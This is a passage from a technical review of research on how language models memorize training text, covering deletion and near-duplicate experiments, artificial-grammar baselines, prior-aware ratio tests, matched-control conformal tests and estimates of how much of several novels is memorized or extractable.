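The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The share was fairly stable across model sizes.

Deleting exact matches leaves behind any copy that differs by even one token. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which removed every stretch of text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a listed sequence. The model trained on the data left by the 5-token filter completed only about 1% of the sequences. But that filter also removed 31% of the training data, presumably because ordinary five-token phrases are common. The 10-token filter removed less than 2%.

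Many sequences that survived exact deletion were boilerplate. Genealogy websites ask the same questions about every surname ("What is the English Ragsdale family crest and coat of arms?"), so deleting the Ragsdale page leaves the same question about other families. Others included study-guide citations, library catalogue notes, a standard definition of dyslexia and famous quotations. Under the strictest filter, the remaining sequences were mostly patterns a model could continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

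Liu and colleagues checked this shift in three ways. They tested whether OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on different data, could complete the surviving sequences. They ran the same test on a model trained on a separate part of the same web collection. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which sequences simply continued a pattern. On all three measures, the share of predictable patterns grew as the filter became stricter.

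They also picked a few surviving sequences at random and searched the training data for similar text. Every one had near-duplicates that the filter had missed. The researchers found no case of what they call creative generalization, in which a model completes a distinctive passage without having seen a close variant of it or a pattern it follows.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated the exact-deletion test with much more training data. To save computing power, they ran it alongside nine unrelated experiments while training a single 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They picked 1,000 sequences that an existing model, OLMo 2 1B, had memorized, and replaced every piece of training text that contained one of them. The new model still completed 74.4% of the sequences according to the main text, or "above 60%" according to the supplement. They did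 not try stricter filters.

Software licences and advertisements for a genealogy service stood out among the memorized texts, which may be why the share was higher than in the original study. Deleting one memorized Apache licence notice, which begins with "Copyright 2013", would not remove otherwise identical notices from 2012 or 2014.

The baseline for both percentages is below 100%, because Bordt and Pawelczyk chose the sequences by testing one particular model. They also tested the original OLMo 2 1B, which had the sequences in its data, at different points in training. It completed the most sequences at the checkpoint they had used to choose them, and fewer at others. Some failures after deletion are therefore ordinary variation between models, and the deletion had even less effect than the percentages suggest.

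### Teaching a model a text from damaged copies

Near-duplicates can teach a model a passage that never appears intact in its data. Liu and colleagues tested how far this can go by fine-tuning (further training) open models from Google and Alibaba, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on a small amount of new text. The targets were three texts of about 250 tokens each, all too recent for the models to have seen: part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a social media post about tokens, and part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip.

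For each target, the researchers made 2,000 damaged copies, though most of the experiments needed fewer than 1,000. They used three kinds of damage:

- **Chunks.** Each copy kept only some short stretches of the text and filled the rest with random tokens. Chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed to teach the models the text, and only some models succeeded with chunks of 100.
- **Replaced tokens.** Random tokens took the place of some of the real ones, in different positions in each copy. Even the smallest model learned to write out its target word for word when half of the tokens in every copy were random.
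- **Flipped capitals.** Random letters switched between upper and lower case, which changes how software splits the words into tokens. This generally worked too.

Random replacement works because the errors differ from copy to copy. If half of the tokens are random, the right token still appears at any given position in about 1,000 of the 2,000 copies, while any particular wrong token rarely appears there. A model that learns the most common continuation will recover the original. This result also casts doubt on the goldfish loss, a proposed defence against memorization that skips some tokens in each training passage. If the data contain several versions of a passage with gaps in different places, a model can still learn all of it.

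Larger models generally needed less intact copies. In some configurations, a few training steps were enough.

### Do near-duplicates count as training data?

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, object that the sequences in the deletion experiments were never really unseen. Near-duplicates, they argue, are in effect members of the training data, because the model has seen their content. They define membership with a tolerance:

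a sequence s is a member if the training data contain any sequence of the same length within distance ε of s

The distance could be the number of token changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. With ε = 0, only exact copies count. With a larger ε, the Ragsdale page is still a member after its deletion, because pages about other surnames differ from it by only a few tokens. The retrained model's completion of the page is therefore still evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues add that it is unsurprising that a model can still complete a famous passage, such as a quotation from the US Constitution.

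Liu and colleagues had already conceded most of this. They describe the surviving sequences as either "de facto members" of the training data under some other definition or too simple to need memorizing, and they say the damaged copies clearly contain information about the target. The two papers, which share an author, Percy Liang of Stanford, differ mainly over what the experiments imply.

Cooper and colleagues read the earlier paper as arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, but most of its argument is narrower. The experiments show that a model can complete a passage whose exact wording was not in its training data, and that deleting the exact wording does not guarantee that the model will stop producing it. Both findings hold even if every near-duplicate counts as a member of the training data.

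Widening the definition of membership also doesn't cover every case. A model can continue a count in Roman numerals without having seen anything within a few tokens of that sequence. The damaged copies are a harder case, because replacing half the tokens in a 250-token text leaves about 125 that differ from the original, and no sensible tolerance would treat that as a near-duplicate. Yet models trained on such copies reproduce the text exactly. Liu and colleagues conclude that any definition that compares sequences one at a time will miss information spread over many of them, whichever distance it uses.

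But someone who already had the text made those copies deliberately, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not get the same effect with naturally occurring data. The objection therefore seems right for ordinary training data: a model that confidently completes a long and distinctive passage has almost certainly seen that passage or something very close to it. The evidence is limited, because the search for near-duplicates covered only a few of the surviving sequences and the suffixes were only 25 tokens long.

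High confidence may show that a model has memorized a family of similar texts without showing which of them it saw. Which text the model saw may not matter to someone who wants to know whether it has stored the wording of a licence, but it matters a great deal to an author who wants to prove that a developer used one particular copy of a book.

### Sources with a known best prediction

Researchers who write the rules of an artificial language can calculate how much confidence general competence can justify. If a model predicts its training strings better than perfect knowledge of the rules would allow, it must have memorized something about those particular strings. Nobody can calculate an exact limit for English, because the best possible prediction of the next word is unknown.

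Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built a small grammar for this purpose. It has 60 tokens in six categories of 10, named A, B, C, D, E and U. Every string has one token from each category. A to E always come in that order, and the U token comes either first or last. This allows two million grammatical strings, all equally likely.

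They measured the information in a string in bits, as −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. A string with a probability of one half has 1 bit, and each further halving adds another. Two calculations provide fixed points for comparison:

- A model that knows nothing gives each of the 60 tokens the same probability at every position. A string then has 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.
- A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training data, gives every grammatical string a probability of one in two million. A string then has log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits.

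Learning the grammar can save at most 14.51 bits on average (20.93 − 35.44 = −14.51). Nothing in the grammar distinguishes the training strings from other grammatical strings. Since probabilities must add up to 1, a model can save more than 14.51 bits on the training strings only by taking probability away from other strings, and to do that it must retain information about which strings it was trained on.

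The researchers trained three small models on one million of the two million strings and held back some of the others for testing. At first, scores on the training strings and the unseen strings improved together, approaching −14.51 bits. The smallest model's scores stayed near that value. In the two larger models, scores on the training strings later fell below it while scores on the unseen strings rose again, and the gap was widest in the largest model.

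In this design, a large amount of memorization makes only a small difference to confidence in the training strings. A model that had memorized all million training strings and ruled out all others would give each one a probability of one in a million, or 19.93 bits. That is only one bit better than a model that knew the grammar perfectly, and raises the average token probability by about 12%. Without the calculated baseline, nobody could tell that such a small difference was due to memorization.

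Wang and colleagues also calculated how often a training string had a higher probability than an unseen one, which equals the AUC of a membership test that ranks strings by probability. This figure began near 50% for all three models and ended modestly above 50% for the smallest, at about 88% for the middle one, and at almost 100% for the largest. Tests on natural text rarely come close to the largest model's result, in part because some texts are much easier to predict than others. Here every grammatical string is equally hard to predict, so any consistent difference in probability comes from training. The models also went through their data about 128 times.

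The idea of measuring memorization in bits comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by John Morris and colleagues. Wang and colleagues explain that a model's probabilities can be used to compress text, and that the compressed length approximates the shortest possible description of the text for someone who has the model. The better the model predicts a text, whether from general rules or from memory, the shorter this description becomes. The grammar study compares training strings with unseen ones and with the calculated limit, rather than using Morris and colleagues' full method for estimating what they call unintended memorization.

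The two groups also disagree about the order in which models learn. According to Wang and colleagues, Morris and colleagues hold that a model memorizes individual examples until it runs out of capacity and only then begins to generalize. In the grammar experiments, generalization came first. But those experiments used tiny models and six perfectly regular categories, so they may not be a good guide to how large models learn from text full of exceptions.

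### How far memorization can exceed the limit

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, used a different artificial source and a much larger model, with about 272 million parameters. The source has 1,024 tokens, and the chance of each next token depends only on the token just before it. Its entropy rate is the lowest average loss that any model can reach on new text from the source:

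H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ln Pᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is how often token i occurs and Pᵢⱼ is the chance that token j follows it. The researchers changed these chances to make the source more or less predictable. They trained a model on two million tokens from each version, going through them about 65 times.

The table converts their losses into average token probabilities. The last column shows the share of 50-token training passages that the model, given at least 1,024 tokens of context, reproduced exactly by greedy decoding.

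| Source | Best possible on new text | Model on new text | Model on training text | Training passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable | 0.19 | 0.017 | 0.87 | 69% |
| Intermediate | 0.0066 | 0.00004 | 0.74 | 55% |
| Least predictable | 0.0011 | 0.000004 | 0.44 | 40% |

On training text from the most predictable source, the model's average token probability was 0.87, while a perfect predictor would average only 0.19 on new text. Over 50 tokens, that difference compounds to a factor of about 10³². Because a model's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the chance that it gives a newly drawn passage at least c times its true probability is at most one in c. Memorization is therefore the only realistic explanation for a factor of 10³². Consistent with this, the model never reproduced a passage of new text exactly.

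The table also shows that confidence can't be interpreted without a baseline. An average token probability of 0.44 would be unremarkable for English prose, but for the least predictable source it is about 400 times what a perfect predictor could achieve.

The repetition caused the memorization. When Shin and Kim trained the same model on 140 million tokens from each source, with little repetition, its loss on new text was within 0.04 to 0.07 nats (units of loss calculated with natural logarithms) of the best possible value.

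They also found that overfitting is not a reliable measure of how much a model has memorized, because a model can get better at predicting new text while also reciting more of its training text. They mainly studied a training technique that replaces 15% of the input tokens with random ones. On the two less predictable sources, the technique reduced the late rise in loss on unseen text by about 60%, but the share of training passages the model could reproduce rose from 55% to 79% on one source and from 40% to 56% on the other.

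### What the comparison depends on

When a passage appears in many documents, leaving out one at a time barely changes the model's confidence in it, because the other copies remain. The scores for all the village newsletter's issues would add up to almost zero, although removing every issue would make the motto almost impossible to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that documents built from templates likewise had little influence on one another, because that influence was shared among so many similar documents. Researchers therefore have to decide which texts to leave out together, and their choice can greatly change the result. In the deletion experiments, changing the rule for what counted as a copy reduced the share of sequences the model completed from 40% to 1%.

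A score also depends on everything else in the training data. If a second website reprints an article, the article's score falls, even though the model may now be better at reciting it. When each model trains on a random quarter of the data, 56% of the models train on neither of an article's two near-duplicates. A model trained on the full collection without the article would still have both in its data, so its confidence would fall less than the score suggests. Counterfactual memorization therefore depends on the collection and the training method, and the same text could score very differently in another model's data.

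This approach also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,200 models, all of them orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. Liu and colleagues needed a new training run for every combination of model size and filter. Combining several experiments in one run reduces the computation needed. The ten experiments that Bordt and Pawelczyk combined changed only 1.8% of the training tokens and had little effect on the model's general performance. But someone still has to train a model from scratch with access to all the data. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model, so most researchers replace the model that never saw the text with a substitute that takes less compute.

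## How can confidence be compared with a baseline without retraining?

Researchers can get a baseline from the model they are testing, without training another. One way is to measure the model's confidence in the same suffix after a different prefix, which shows how likely it is to write those words anyway. Another is to use the same procedure to measure its confidence on comparable passages that it can't have seen. The second method is more trustworthy because researchers can choose a false-positive rate in advance, but the passages must really be comparable.

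### Dividing by how common the suffix is

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, start from Bayes' rule. For a prefix p and a suffix s,

P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) ÷ P(p)

P(s | p) is the sequence probability of the suffix after its own prefix, and P(s) is its average probability over all sorts of prefixes. The formula gives two reasons why P(s | p) might be high. The suffix may be common everywhere, like "John Doe", which a model might write after "The murder was committed by" without having stored that sentence. Or the suffix and prefix may belong together, so that seeing the suffix makes this particular prefix much more likely than usual. Dividing both sides by P(s) removes the effect of a common suffix:

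P(s | p) ÷ P(s) = P(p | s) ÷ P(p)

A ratio of 1 means that the prefix makes no difference. In an invented example, a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.02 after the murder prefix and 0.0005 on average, a ratio of 40. The model is equally confident in "Ilse Varnhagen" after the opening of a particular passenger list, but gives that name a probability of only one in a billion on average, so the ratio is 20 million.

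Nobody can compute P(s) exactly, because that would mean trying every possible prefix. Tiwari and colleagues instead draw 5,000 random passages from the training data, calculate the probability of the suffix after each one, and take the average:

estimated P(s) = (1/c) × Σ P(s | qᵢ), summed over c random prefixes q₁ to q_c

The estimate is correct on average, and its variance with c prefixes is at most 1/(4c). For 5,000 prefixes, the standard error is therefore at most about 0.007, but this bound is of little use for a suffix whose true average probability is one in a billion. A handful of prefixes may also account for most of the average. If only one prefix in 100,000 makes the suffix likely, a sample of 5,000 will probably contain no such prefix. The estimate of P(s) will then be too low and the ratio too high.

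A sequence counts as "prior-aware memorized" if P(s | p) exceeds m, so that the model has a real chance of producing the suffix, and the ratio exceeds n. Tiwari and colleagues set m at 0.01 for 4-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes, which correspond to average token probabilities of 0.32 and 0.83. They set n by splitting stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration" in half and averaging their ratios. They recalculate n for every model, but it doesn't correspond to any particular false-positive rate.

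### How the ratio compares with retraining

Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization, which requires retraining. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and picked 50 prefix-suffix pairs whose suffix was a name. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurred about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurred once. For each pair, they trained another model without that pair but left the name in place everywhere else.

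The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, so they share about half of their variation. Tiwari and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and recommend the ratio for ranking sequences, not as a replacement for the counterfactual score. One reason is that the ratio levels off for the most strongly memorized pairs. Repeated exposure makes the suffix more likely after other prefixes too, so the numerator and denominator both rise.

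They then applied the test to Meta's Llama and OPT models. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed the first threshold failed the second. All of these would count as memorized under an older definition based on P(s | p) alone. The 90% figure comes from 4-token names, many of them names of politicians, celebrities and countries. In larger models, more sequences passed both thresholds, but the share of high-probability sequences that also passed the ratio test was generally lower.

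Tiwari and colleagues also tested 1,000 sequences that each occur only once in the Pile, the collection of text they used for OPT. About 40% failed the ratio test. Liu and colleagues found in their deletion experiments that a sequence can occur only once and still have many near-duplicates, which might help explain this result.

There are reasons to treat these percentages with caution. For 50-token suffixes, only 4 to 29 of about 5,000 sequences passed both thresholds, depending on n and the size of the OPT model. The example scores are also puzzling. "Special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" has a score of 3.0. If that were a plain ratio, a model that gave the name a probability of 0.01 after its original prefix would also write it after about one random passage in 300, which is hard to believe for the name of a lawyer known for Watergate. The scores may be on a compressed scale.

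A model can also fail the ratio test despite having learned something specific. A model that writes "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" has learned a name and probably a fact. Failing the test only suggests that it didn't need this particular sentence to learn them.

### Why counting passes the test

Suppose a prefix counts from 201 to 225 and the suffix continues from 226 to 250. Almost any capable model would give the suffix a high probability, say 0.95. Random passages about gardening or football wouldn't suggest starting at 226, so the suffix's average probability after them might be one in 100 million. The ratio is then 95 million, and the sequence passes both thresholds. But the model could predict the suffix without having memorized it, by counting up from the last number in the prefix.

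The ratio measures how much the suffix depends on the prefix. Memorization creates this dependence, but so does any rule for deriving the suffix from the prefix, such as arithmetic, translation or copying. The genealogy pages from the deletion experiments would cause the same problem. If the prefix mentions the Ragsdale family, the model can put "Ragsdale" into a standard question about coats of arms, which it would hardly ever do after an unrelated prefix.

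Something similar may have affected the highest-scoring name that Tiwari and colleagues list, "South Atlantic Sea Zone", which scored 4,052. It comes from a data file, and the prefix already contains the words "Sea Zone", so the model could have copied half of the suffix. Their high-scoring 50-token passages include many web links, database records and other heavily formatted text. Models do memorize such material, but its format also makes much of the text predictable from the prefix.

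A low ratio is therefore good evidence that a suffix is simply common. A high ratio excludes that explanation, but the model could still have either memorized the suffix or predicted it from a rule. The method also needs random samples of the model's training text. Tiwari and colleagues have not adapted it to assistants, whose later training changes what a typical prefix looks like.

### Comparing a passage with text the model can't have seen

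In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use as their baseline control texts that resemble the passage under test in source, format and length, but that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training data was collected. They score the passage and the controls in the same way, and claim memorization only if the passage scores higher than nearly all the controls.

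In an extreme example, Cooper and colleagues gave the assistant version of OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia entries and told it to repeat them word for word. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 openings from its training data, and it also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 openings it had never seen, because it was copying from the prompt. Without the unseen openings as a control, the first result could be mistaken for a lot of memorization.

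A test proposed by Schwarzschild and colleagues can also count text as memorized when the model never saw it in training. The test counts a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that the model memorized the Gretzky quotation, though it may well have.

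To turn the comparison into a decision, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical method based only on ranks. With N controls, the candidate's p-value is

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has memorized a report from a parish magazine of 2021. She collects 99 similar reports from issues published after the model's training and splits each into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The model gives the candidate's suffix a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The five highest-scoring controls are these:

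| Rank among the controls | Probability of the suffix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Two controls score higher than the candidate, so the p-value is (1 + 2) ÷ 100 = 0.03. The researcher can claim memorization if she has decided to accept a false-positive rate of 5%, but not if she has decided on 1%.

She could also use a threshold. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, because 5% of 100 scores (the 99 controls plus the candidate) is 5. The candidate must therefore score strictly higher than 9 × 10⁻⁷. At 1%, it must beat every control. She can't use a rate below 1% with 99 controls, because even a candidate that beats them all has a p-value of 0.01.

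If the 2021 report was not in the training data and is otherwise just like the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, whatever the distribution of scores. Ties count against the report, so they can only make a false claim less likely.

This guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the researcher could have drawn. A different 99 reports would give a different threshold, and a formula that Cooper and colleagues use implies that the true false-positive rate of her 5% test is probably between about 2% and 10%. The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time. If she tested 1,000 unseen reports, she should expect to wrongly flag about 50. Cooper and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance of even one false claim to 0.1% across 5,000 candidates would take about five million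 controls.

A candidate that fails the test may still be memorized, since a different prompt might bring it out.

### Does the matched comparison handle counting?

Anything that makes a model equally confident in seen and unseen text also raises the threshold. If the candidate counts from 201 to 250 and the controls are other counting sequences, all will have probabilities close to 1, and the candidate won't stand out. Cooper and colleagues informally tested this with repeated phrases on Llama 3.1 70B. The model continued repetitions of the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope" just as readily as repetitions of the common phrase "I love you".

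But the controls have to share whatever makes the candidate predictable. If the researcher compared a counting sequence with 99 ordinary parish reports, the model would be more confident in the sequence than in any of the reports. The 5% limit on false positives would still hold for parish reports in general, since hardly any of them consist of counting, but the test would wrongly flag nearly every one that did.

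The matched comparison works with any score, including the ratio that Tiwari and colleagues use, so researchers could set n from matched controls instead of stock phrases. This would give the ratio test a known false-positive rate.

### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They used a 50-token prefix for each passage and varied the suffix length.

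With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes from its training data. The false-positive rate from the controls was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. Researchers who tested only training text would have attributed the full 7.54% to memorization.

For 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. Even this figure is too high. It comes from a single control, and that passage turned out to contain older text that had probably been in the training data. (One control in 5,000 is 0.02%, but the formula adds one for the candidate.)

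At the other extreme, the model's top choice for a single next token was correct for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls, so getting one token right is almost no evidence of memorization.

Cooper and colleagues also scored each suffix by its sequence probability, as in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. For a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, they set the threshold at the fifth-highest control score, which was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for 50-token suffixes. The share of training passages that cleared the threshold, minus the false-positive rate, was 1.06% at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50 tokens. The longer suffixes gave evidence of more memorization, although the model reproduced far fewer of them.

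A careful search found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. Such contamination makes the test identify too few passages as memorized. At the strictest setting, where a candidate must beat every control, removing those 12 raised the share of passages identified as memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%.

A difference in dates has the opposite effect. Duan and colleagues found that newer Wikipedia articles are harder to predict, and here all the controls are newer than the candidates. If the average log-probability were only 0.05 per token lower for the 2024 entries, the typical probability of a 50-token suffix would fall by a factor of about 12. The threshold could then be too low, and some of the passages above it could just be easier to predict. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match between controls and candidates can push the false-positive rate above the stated level.

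### Pairs of books by the same author

To measure how much of a book a model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues compared the book with a later one by the same author. They tested four pairs on Llama 3.1 70B, using the same overlapping windows as in their earlier book study. For each pair, they set the threshold at the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

New books often quote old ones, so the researchers first removed such quotations from the control. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". If left in, a single famous line could have set the threshold for the whole book. They removed a passage only after a person confirmed it came from an earlier source.

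The table shows how much of each older book lies in suffixes above the threshold, and how much remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share of book above it | Share at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
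| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was also in the training data, but only one of its windows scored above the threshold. This is a useful check on the method, because if older books scored higher simply due to their age, this one should have too.

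These thresholds don't have a false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so the thousands of windows from one book are not independent controls. Each threshold is the highest score found in one later book, and another book by the same author might have contained a higher one. The thresholds range from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which suggests that this maximum varies a lot. Most of the coverage remains at a threshold 100,000 times higher, which is reassuring.

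The earlier book study required a probability of at least 0.1%, or 10⁻³. That was 18 orders of magnitude higher than even the highest of the new thresholds, so the study missed a lot of text that the model had memorized but was unlikely to produce.

### What the thresholds mean per token

A 50-token sequence with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has a geometric mean token probability of 0.38, which is quite high for a novel. Such a low sequence probability therefore does not prove that the model doesn't know the text. The table converts three of the thresholds to average token probabilities.

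| Text and model | Length of suffix | Threshold for the suffix | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B | 10 tokens | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B | 50 tokens | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.79 |
| *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B | 50 tokens | 10⁻²¹ | 0.38 |

The two Wikipedia thresholds are directly comparable because they use the same model, prefixes and 5,000 controls, and both have a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, an average confidence of 0.80 over 50 tokens would count as evidence of memorization, but an average of 0.99 over 10 tokens would not. The *Da Vinci Code* figure comes from a different model and kind of text and has no false-positive rate, so it doesn't show that novels need a lower threshold than encyclopedias. Part of the gap is due to the contaminated Wikipedia controls, which raised the 50-token threshold.

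Modest confidence over a long passage can be stronger evidence of memorization than high confidence over a short one, because long passages contain more tokens that are hard to guess. Among thousands of 10-token suffixes, a few will be entirely predictable, perhaps because they repeat a name from the prefix or finish a standard phrase. The model can be nearly certain of these without having seen them, so a 10-token suffix stands out only if the model is nearly certain of it. Far fewer 50-token suffixes are predictable throughout. Nearly 90% of the Wikipedia controls at that length contained at least one token outside the model's top 40, which gave the whole suffix a probability of zero.

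Suppose a competent model that has never seen a 50-token passage gives 40 of its tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the other ten a probability of 0.05 each. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.54. If training on the passage raises the ten difficult tokens to 0.35, the mean becomes 0.80, just enough to pass the Wikipedia threshold. Each of those ten tokens is now seven times as probable, so the passage is 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, times as probable. The model still isn't confident in any of those ten tokens, and greedy decoding might get several of them wrong.

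A 10-token passage with the same mix would have only two difficult tokens. The same change would raise the passage's probability by a factor of 49, from 0.002 to 0.11, still far below the threshold of 0.95.

A longer passage gives more evidence of memorization only if the added tokens are hard to predict. Counting correctly from 1 to 1,000 is no more evidence than counting to 10. For the same reason, no single level of token confidence separates memorized text from predictable text. The right threshold depends on the length of the passage and on how confident the model is in similar text it has not seen.

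### Memorized but practically out of reach

A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability just above 10⁻²¹ counts as memorized, but in practice nobody will see the model produce it by chance. It would take about 3 divided by the probability, or 3 × 10²¹ attempts, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Cooper and colleagues calculate that this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

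They therefore propose a definition of extractable memorization with two conditions. The passage must score above a threshold set with matched controls, which is the evidence that the model has memorized it. A fixed procedure must also be able to produce it within a realistic number of queries with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In their example, which allows 100,000 queries, a suffix needs a probability of at least 3 × 10⁻⁵, or an average token probability of about 0.81 over 50 tokens.

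Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by the matched comparison, but only 12.3% of the book can be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries. Allowing up to five token changes raises the extractable share to 18.7%.

A passage can also be easy to generate without being memorized. OLMo 2 32B, for example, readily produces some 10-token suffixes that were not in its training data. An author worried about readers getting free copies will care most about what the model can produce in practice, but evidence of memorization is enough for someone who wants to know whether training left a trace of the book in the model.

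Whether extraction is realistic depends on the method. Cooper and colleagues also used a form of beam search that takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples and returns 800 likely continuations. It recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including passages covering 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. But they prompted the model with text from the book and checked the results against it, and someone without a copy would not know which of the 800 continuations was real.

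### When no good control exists

Some texts cannot have a matched control. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large model's training data, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare them with. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a broader group of unseen texts, such as recent mysteries or English prose in general, and stating clearly which group was used. If the group is recent mysteries, a high score shows that the model predicts the Holmes stories more easily than those mysteries. Some of that difference could come from Victorian phrases that the model learned from other books of the period.

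The choice of controls alone can change the result. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested OLMo 2 1B on 12 famous lines from literature and history, using the average loss per token as the score. The AUC was 0.83 when the controls were the same lines with a word or two changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written sentences in plain modern English. With only 12 lines, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the difference is a rough estimate.

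A real sentence with one word changed is a seriously flawed control, even though it keeps the original's author, subject and length. Nik Khah replaced single words in 92 sentences from the middle of six classic novels with close synonyms. The model assigned a higher probability to the original in over 90% of the pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token, or about 1.5 times the probability per token on average. But the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once in the training data or more than a hundred times. The most likely explanation is that the author's word usually fits the sentence better than a substitute does. A memorization test based on these pairs would therefore look more than 90% accurate while mostly measuring good word choice.

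For the famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies in the training data, the gap grew with model size, from 0.55 nats at 1 billion parameters to 0.93 at 13 billion. Memorization probably explains some of that growth. Cooper and colleagues' definition counts near-duplicates as members, so under it an edited line would usually not be a valid control.

Another way to avoid controls is to give the same sentence to two existing models with different training data. Nik Khah did this with the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, using 747 sentences from the six novels and counting the exact copies of each sentence in each family's training data. Sentences from *Moby Dick*, for example, typically appeared about a hundred times in OLMo 2's data and about ten times in Pythia's. If copies make a sentence easier to predict, the family with more copies in its training data should have the lower loss.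 The difficulty of the sentence mostly cancels out in this comparison.

Among sentences from the same novel, the correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, which has the expected sign but accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The correlation across the six whole novels was −0.94, but this might simply reflect OLMo 2 predicting Melville's style better than Pythia does. The comparison is weakest for famous lines, which should be the most strongly memorized, because they are common in both training collections and so neither model can stand in for one trained without them.

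Choosing at random which texts go into the training data gives the cleanest controls. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models built this way to study memorization. Passages from books, biographies and test questions were inserted at random, so the texts left out differ from the inserted ones only by chance. This approach is useful for checking methods that don't require retraining, but it can't be applied to a model that someone else has already trained because it requires control over training from the start.

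## Does a confident factual answer show that the model has learned the fact?

A confident answer doesn't show that the model has learned the fact, even when the answer is correct. Suppose a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where the author of *Pippi Longstocking* came from, it may have stored only one sentence about her, or it may give "Sweden" a high probability after any Swedish-sounding name. The probability of "Sweden" could be the same in all three cases.

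Comparing a sentence with unseen controls can show that a model has stored the sentence's wording, but not that it has learned the fact. A model that has learned a fact should still answer correctly when the question is reworded, so researchers have tested models by rephrasing questions. They have also replaced the people in the questions, sometimes with people who don't exist, to see whether the answer depends on who is named.

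### Four reasons for the next word

The Lindgren example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* by Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024). They developed a method called PrISM for collecting clear examples of four situations and applied it to GPT-2 XL and two of Meta's Llama 2 models. The table gives a GPT-2 XL example of each situation and the number of samples for each model.

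| Situation | Prompt and predicted word | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" | 3,282 | 2,917 | 2,822 |
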